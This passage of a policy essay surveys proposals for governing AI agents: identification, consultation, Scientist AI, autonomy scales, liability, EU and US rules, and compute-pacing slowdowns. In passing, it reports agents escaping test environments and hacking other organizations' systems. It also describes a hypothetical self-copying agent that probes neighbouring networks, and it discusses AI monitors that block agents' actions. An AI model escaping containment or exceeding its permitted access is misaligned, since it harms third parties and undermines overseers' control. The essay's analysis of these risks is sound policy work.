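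A missing document doesn't prove that a company did no testing, and Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents themselves. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but developers of only four of the 30 agents commented substantively. The index also predates Muse and Dots. Still, an outsider who has been harmed needs to know what the agent was, who runs it and whether anyone checked that it was safe. For most of these products, at least one of those answers was not public.

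OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent shows that identification is technically possible. It digitally signs each request it sends, and the website can check the signature against a key that OpenAI has published. None of the other 29 agents did this.

### What laboratories asked the public

AI labs have sometimes asked ordinary people for advice. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the results. That year OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to help set rules for AI. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people in various countries how its models should respond to contentious requests.

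All of these exercises were about how AI should behave, not whether companies should build agents or whether people would prefer the same money to go into better advisers. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab came closer in 2025 when it held a public forum on AI agents with several companies, including Meta, but the discussion was about how agents should work. Someone asked when an agent should request permission can answer "always", but the question gives her no way to say she would rather not have an agent.

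These exercises also recruited members of the general public, which is sensible for broad questions about values but less useful for learning about harm to particular groups. A random sample of 1,000 Americans would probably contain no wiki moderators and perhaps one or two travel agents. The companies were also free to ignore the answers, though Anthropic, to its credit, chose to use them to train an experimental model.

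### Pedestrians, taxis and number plates

Companies rarely consult everyone a product might affect, and with good reason. Carmakers don't consult pedestrians before selling a car, but pedestrians can rely on traffic laws passed by their representatives, courts that can award damages, and drivers' insurance. On this view, people affected by AI agents already have a say as voters, customers and people who can sue, so laboratories don't need to create another way for them to have one.

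The Medicare breach partly supports this view. Australians know the dates because a senator, Fatima Payman, asked the government for the documents and a minister released them. Parliament obtained this information within months, and no consultation exercise would have produced it. A Canadian tribunal also made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's mistake. Companies that rely on customers' trust have a further reason to avoid scandals.

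The people who take part in consultations are often those with the most to lose from change, and they may not represent anyone else. If cities had let taxi drivers decide whether to allow ride-hailing apps, passengers would probably have had to do without them. Nurses who bargain over AI know a lot about patient safety, but they are also protecting their jobs, and patients have no part in the bargaining. Well-funded groups can also dominate an open consultation, and *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) warns that they could use swarms of agents to overwhelm the process. If 100 agents each wrote a comment every two minutes, they would produce 3,000 in an hour. The paper also notes that small campaigning groups could use agents to draft proposals they would otherwise have no time to write.

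The speed of AI development is a weaker objection to consulting people. Their preferences about their work don't change with every release, although a six-month consultation about a particular model would often end after its successor had come out. The Stanford team surveyed 1,500 workers in five months, and a laboratory with billions in revenue could repeat the survey every year.

Cars also come with rules that help injured people get compensation, and agents lack an equivalent. A pedestrian can sue a driver because the car has a number plate, the driver has to stop after an accident and the insurer has to pay. A website owner can't sue the operator of an agent that looks like an ordinary visitor. Nobody can claim compensation for a break-in that the laboratory hasn't disclosed, and voters can't react to it. Markets help least, since the wiki's moderator was never OpenAI's customer and had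 no business to take elsewhere.

Employers can identify and consult workers before installing an agent, and unions and works councils already know how to negotiate. But nobody can predict which strangers an agent will affect. Giving agents a visible identity and setting a deadline for telling people they have been harmed would probably help these strangers more than a seat on a committee, and neither measure would require a laboratory to make its agents less capable.

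## Can the direction be changed?

Giving agents a visible identity and setting deadlines for reporting harm would change how companies run agents, but companies would still build them. Some researchers, lawmakers and AI lab leaders want to go further. Their proposals range from building a different kind of AI to slowing development, and they differ in whose incentives they would change.

### An AI that explains and never acts

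Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, wants to develop a powerful alternative to agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls it "Scientist AI". Developers would train it to explain what it observes and to estimate how likely its explanations are, without giving it goals to pursue.

The design has two parts. A "world model" produces theories that could explain the data, and an "inference machine" answers questions by weighing those theories. In symbols, the chance that an action causes harm is

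P(harm | action) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

Suppose a theory with 70% support implies a 1% chance of harm, and a rival theory with 30% support implies a 20% chance. The system should weight each estimate by its theory's support and answer 6.7%. If it used only the most likely theory, it would answer 1%, and its user might go ahead with too much confidence.

Bengio and colleagues also try to keep the system from acquiring goals. If developers rewarded a system whenever its forecasts came true, it might learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. The researchers would therefore train it on a fixed objective that doesn't depend on how its answers affect the world. They would also ask it about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist, so that an election forecast, for example, couldn't take account of its own effect on voters.

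They see three uses for it: helping scientists, checking the actions that agents propose, and helping researchers build smarter AI safely. As a checker, the system would estimate the risk of each action and block those above a limit. That limit would have to be very low for a busy agent. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful action that day is

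1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build such a system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers. By July 2026 it had a formal safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In September, Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to $300 million, as Fortin (2026) reported in *ALL IN 2026*. Anthropic alone, however, has committed more than 2,000 times as much to computing over the coming years.

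Whether Scientist AI can compete probably depends on the job. Bengio and colleagues argue that it could use its own predictions to design experiments, which partly answers Gwern's point that a system has to act to learn. It could work out which experiment would teach it most and leave people to run it. In drug research, where an experiment may take months, an hour's review by a person barely slows the work. A company that wants software to answer 10,000 customers a day would lose far more by waiting for people to approve each answer.

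Other people could also turn such a system into an agent. A programmer could have another model suggest ten actions, ask Scientist AI how likely each is to achieve some goal, run the best one and repeat. This is the main loop that Tallinn asked Karnofsky about in 2011. Keeping goals out of training wouldn't prevent this use. LawZero could refuse to answer such questions and keep the model on its own computers, but those protections would fail if somebody stole the model.

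Using Scientist AI to check agents creates a different problem for anyone who hopes it will replace them. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes the safety case as support for a system that watches and blocks models its customers already run. Bengio and colleagues present this use as a pragmatic fallback in case society builds agents anyway, and it may well prevent a good deal of harm. But if it works well, it would make agents safer and so remove one of the better reasons not to buy them.

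### Drexler's services

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed an earlier alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that general AI could consist of many services, each doing a bounded job with limited time and resources and then stopping. One service might translate a contract, another check the translation, and a third develop better translation software. Together they could do almost anything, including AI research, without any one system having a lasting goal of its own.

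Current products partly resemble this picture. A coding agent often hands small jobs to temporary copies of its model, which report back and then shut down. But laboratories have mostly trained single general models and used them for everything, whereas Drexler emphasized specialized systems. Something also has to connect the services. If a person does it, that person becomes the bottleneck Gwern described, and if a program does it, the whole arrangement starts to look like an agent. Drexler would reply that an agent with a fixed budget and a stopping point is much safer than one without them. That is reasonable, but by saying it he would concede that companies will build agents.

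### Where to draw a line

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) would let companies build agents up to a point. Unlike Feng and colleagues' scale, theirs ranks systems by how much of a program's behavior the AI model controls.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything |
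| Router | Which of several fixed paths to follow | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | How to use a tool, including what to enter into it | What kinds of steps the program takes |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take and when to stop | Which tools exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, once it starts |

Mitchell and colleagues examined how handing control to AI agents affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. A more autonomous system can help with more tasks and needs less guidance, but it also poses greater risks to privacy, safety and security. Their most concrete argument is about security. At the first four levels of autonomy, developers control what code the agent can reach, so they can block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may open a route that nobody planned for. They found no clear benefit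 from full autonomy and prefer systems that leave people some control.

Events have supported the security argument. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into the following year.

The line is hard to apply, though. The paper's table puts any system that writes and runs new code at the top level, which would include Codex, even though Codex worked in a closed environment when OpenAI launched it. Its text defines full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". By that definition Codex is acceptable as long as its environment stays closed, so a regulator would have to judge how secure the environment is. An agent that pays invoices from a company's bank account may write no code and so rank one level lower, although its access to the bank matters much more to a supplier waiting to be paid than its ability to program.

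The analysis also sorts risks without measuring them. It gives good reasons to think that an autonomous system can go wrong in more ways, but it can't show that the harm outweighs the benefit in any particular job. For example, Mitchell and colleagues recall that in 1980 American warning computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles, and that people discovered the error by comparing separate systems. This example strongly supports human checks when a mistake would be irreparable, but it gives little reason to check each edit to a spreadsheet.

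Mitchell and colleagues think much of the confusion comes from writers on AI who don't distinguish levels of autonomy. Others want fully autonomous general AI because it might help to solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that such AI, if anyone builds it, should still leave people some control. This answer would not satisfy Gwern, who thinks human involvement eventually makes the results worse, or a laboratory whose rivals have already removed it. They are also asking companies to give up a profitable product and offering nothing in return, so the limit would have to be enforced by law.

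### Making companies pay

Liability law could make companies count the harm to strangers that, on Acemoglu's theory, they otherwise have no reason to consider.

How well this works depends on whether victims can find the company. In the earlier example, skipping human review saves $40 a task but adds an expected loss of $50. If that loss falls on strangers, who can identify the company in a fraction r of cases, the company expects to pay $50r and keeps the review only when

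50r > 40

which means when r is above 80%. At 60% the bill is $30, and the company does better to drop the review and occasionally pay. Courts could restore the incentive by raising the award from $5,000 to about $8,300, but that would seem unfair to a company that had been easy to find.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses a hypothetical case to explain why identification is difficult. A man lets an agent improve his slow home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults other companies' models and sends out a group of cheap agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI arrives because his home has been using a defense contractor's network. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

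Arbel and colleagues want every action an AI agent takes to be traceable to a responsible person, but they think this won't be enough, because a capable agent may do harm that its owner didn't order or know about. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", which people would own and AI systems would run. Each official act would need a digital certificate, and a court could take the corporation's money. Because an agent needs money and computing power to achieve nearly anything, they expect the agents in charge to avoid breaking the law.

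That works only for agents that plan ahead and respond to penalties, so it wouldn't prevent an agent from misreading an instruction. Companies might also be tempted to put their riskiest agents in corporations with almost no money, so lawmakers would have to require insurance or a minimum level of assets.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes a more conventional proposal in Congress, the SAFE AI Act. This discussion draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Such a rule would be relevant to cases like the Medicare breach, where no customer had given the agent its task. The draft has one Republican backer and would delay most of its measures for 18 months.

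Developers and victims will probably argue most about fault. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's Amodei says he wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI regulation. But a victim would usually have to show that a careful company could have foreseen the harm. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, which Microsoft helped fund, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out that a customer sets an agent's goal while the agent chooses the means, so its actions can surprise everyone. The developer knows the model's weaknesses and the customer knows how it is using the model, but often neither knows both. Reed and colleagues would divide responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew and could control.

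A rule that made developers pay regardless of fault would spare victims this argument. It would also make developers pay for some harm they couldn't have prevented, and might lead them to withhold useful products.

The strongest objection to relying on liability is that a company may not be able to pay for a very large disaster. If an agent caused $1 trillion of damage, even Anthropic's $130 billion in cash and short-term investments would cover only 13% of it. A company therefore has little financial reason to guard against damage beyond what it can pay. Amodei and Mowshowitz both conclude that liability isn't enough without regulation.

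### Brussels, Washington and Manchester

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI by its use and by the power of the underlying model, with no separate rules for agents. For uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, it calls for systems that a person can oversee and stop. Developers of the most powerful general models have to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine those developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. At Anthropic's third-quarter sales pace, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, which a year's sales could easily cover, though a ban from the European market would hurt the company more.

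Older rules that don't mention AI may still favor advice over action. As Reed and colleagues explain, a bank that uses AI only to analyze and present information still has an employee who makes the final decision and can answer for it. If an agent makes the decision, the bank may struggle to explain to its regulator what happened. A cautious bank therefore has a reason to buy AI that only advises, although its employees may eventually approve whatever it suggests.

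The act's weakest point may be its exemption for research. The act generally doesn't cover the testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, but the exemption doesn't extend to tests in real-world conditions. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other organizations' systems. On December 4, 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers think the exemption protects the companies, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The companies could argue that they meant to run closed tests, and the Commission could answer that a test is no longer closed once an agent attacks a real website. If the companies win, European law would do little to restrict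 the agents that laboratories use for their own research, which are often the most capable and have the fewest safeguards.

The United States has moved toward government control over AI releases without passing a law. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary arrangement for the government to see top models up to 30 days before their release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic couldn't restore them until July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

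Laboratories now have a strong incentive to keep officials happy, but it isn't clear what they have to do. Amodei accepts that the government should be able to block public releases and internal use, but he wants a defined procedure to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". His company has reason to worry, since another part of the same government tried to punish it for refusing to allow autonomous weapons. Giving officials an early look at a model also doesn't discourage autonomy itself, because a developer could satisfy them that the model won't help criminals build a weapon, then sell it as an agent that runs all night.

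On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Shared information could help laboratories that would slow down if they trusted one another. But "control" can mean very little. On the scale that Feng and colleagues propose, the user of even the most autonomous agent keeps an emergency off-switch, which a government could count as human control.

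### Six weeks that bought three days

Anthropic's recent delay is the clearest test of what one company can do alone. It put off its next model's pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from text) from November to January, according to the main announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that the industry must slow down enough to proceed safely.

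Anthropic also took several other steps, which some reports confused with this one. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Outside evaluators now work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei said the training delay could last longer if he wasn't satisfied by January.

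The AI Futures Project then used a forecasting model to estimate how long the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the length of the delay. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The model relies on many uncertain assumptions, so the small size of the effect is more informative than the exact number.

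The main reason is that Anthropic's research continues. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods triple what a laboratory can get from the same computing each year. Over six weeks they would add

3^(42/365) − 1 ≈ 13%

so a training run that starts in January would be more efficient than one that started in November. The company can also use the waiting chips for experiments or for further training of existing models, much as OpenAI did after it restricted Astra in August.

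Competition also limits how much one laboratory can delay a dangerous capability by pausing. If laboratory A would reach the capability three weeks before laboratory B, and A stops for six weeks, the capability arrives only three weeks later, because B gets there first. If A was already behind B, the pause doesn't delay the capability at all.

One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to spend the next weeks on later training. Another reader replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. Both comments are fair, but outsiders can't check whether the delay was real because Anthropic doesn't publish how it uses its computing power.

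Amodei's defense is that other companies follow a good example. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz likes the recruiting tactic but objects that Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race too. The six-week delay will be worth much more than three days if other laboratories copy it, but it is too early to tell whether they will.

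### What a joint slowdown would need

Many people inside the laboratories want AI companies to be able to slow down together. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown.

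Larsen and Dean propose one such tool in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). Each company would log every job that runs on its chips, convert the hours on different chips to a common unit, and label each job by whether it helps make AI more capable. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Governments or the companies could then cap the share of computing that goes to capability research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

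The hard part is labeling research as safety or capability work, because some of it is both. For example, teaching an agent to follow instructions more closely makes it both safer and more useful. Larsen and Dean would count such work as capability research, which closes a loophole but puts some safety work under the cap. A company could also rent computing elsewhere and leave it out of the accounts. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method wouldn't withstand determined cheating, though they think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's computing, a company under a 15% cap might be using 21%, or two fifths more than its allowance.

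A cap on research could also put more agents into use. In Larsen and Dean's hypothetical example, the slowdown cuts capability research from 64% of a company's computing to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. Much of that computing would run agents, so people could delegate far more work to existing agents even though AI would improve more slowly.

Waiting periods are a more direct response to the research race. Amodei suggests a legal ban, for an initial 60 to 90 days, on using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that if companies applied a 14-day wait to every new model, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. With the longer wait, the delays would be about two months for AI research and three and a half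 to five months for office work. A short wait achieves more than the six-week delay because it applies to each new model. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, slightly favors a cap but would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect later.

### Who gains from a freeze

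The usual objection to a slowdown is competition with China, and people who favor slowing down disagree about how to answer it. Lifland wants to negotiate with China because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead will last. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is less worried because the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. That advantage could shrink if China pooled its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate. If four companies each had an equal share of the American total, each would still have more than twice as much as all of China, but with nine companies, each would have only about as much as China.

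A slower American industry might also slow China's. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) notes that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. The effect would be smaller if Chinese laboratories made more of their own discoveries.

TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026) reports that China called the idea of slowing down a "Cold War tactic". Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict its supply of chips, so a Chinese official could reasonably see a request to slow down as an attempt to preserve an American lead.

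Smaller companies have a similar complaint. Allyn (2026) reports in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that critics worry a slowdown would strengthen the leading laboratories just as others are trying to catch up. If lawmakers limited only the leaders, the other companies would catch up, and the limits would soon have to cover them too.

### Whether companies build agents, or how people use them

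Most of these measures would leave companies with good reasons to build agents. Human oversight rules, audits and safety checks affect how much an agent may do alone and who can stop it. They may even increase sales by making agents more trustworthy. Liability is a slightly stronger deterrent. It could make AI that only gives advice more profitable than agents where mistakes are common and expensive, but in most software work it would probably just lead companies to bring back human approval for some actions.

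Waiting periods can reduce the incentive to build autonomous research agents. If a laboratory produces a new generation of models every three months, a 90-day wait keeps its research agents about one generation behind its newest models. The agents would still be useful, but the laboratory would gain less from rushing to make them autonomous. A ban of the kind Mitchell and colleagues want could stop companies from building the most autonomous agents altogether, if governments could agree on how to define those agents and enforce the ban on laboratories' internal systems as well as their products.

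Governments could change the direction without banning anything by funding the AI advisers that Acemoglu prefers, as they once funded solar power. The Canadian and German money for LawZero is a small example, though part of LawZero's work is to make companies' agents safer.
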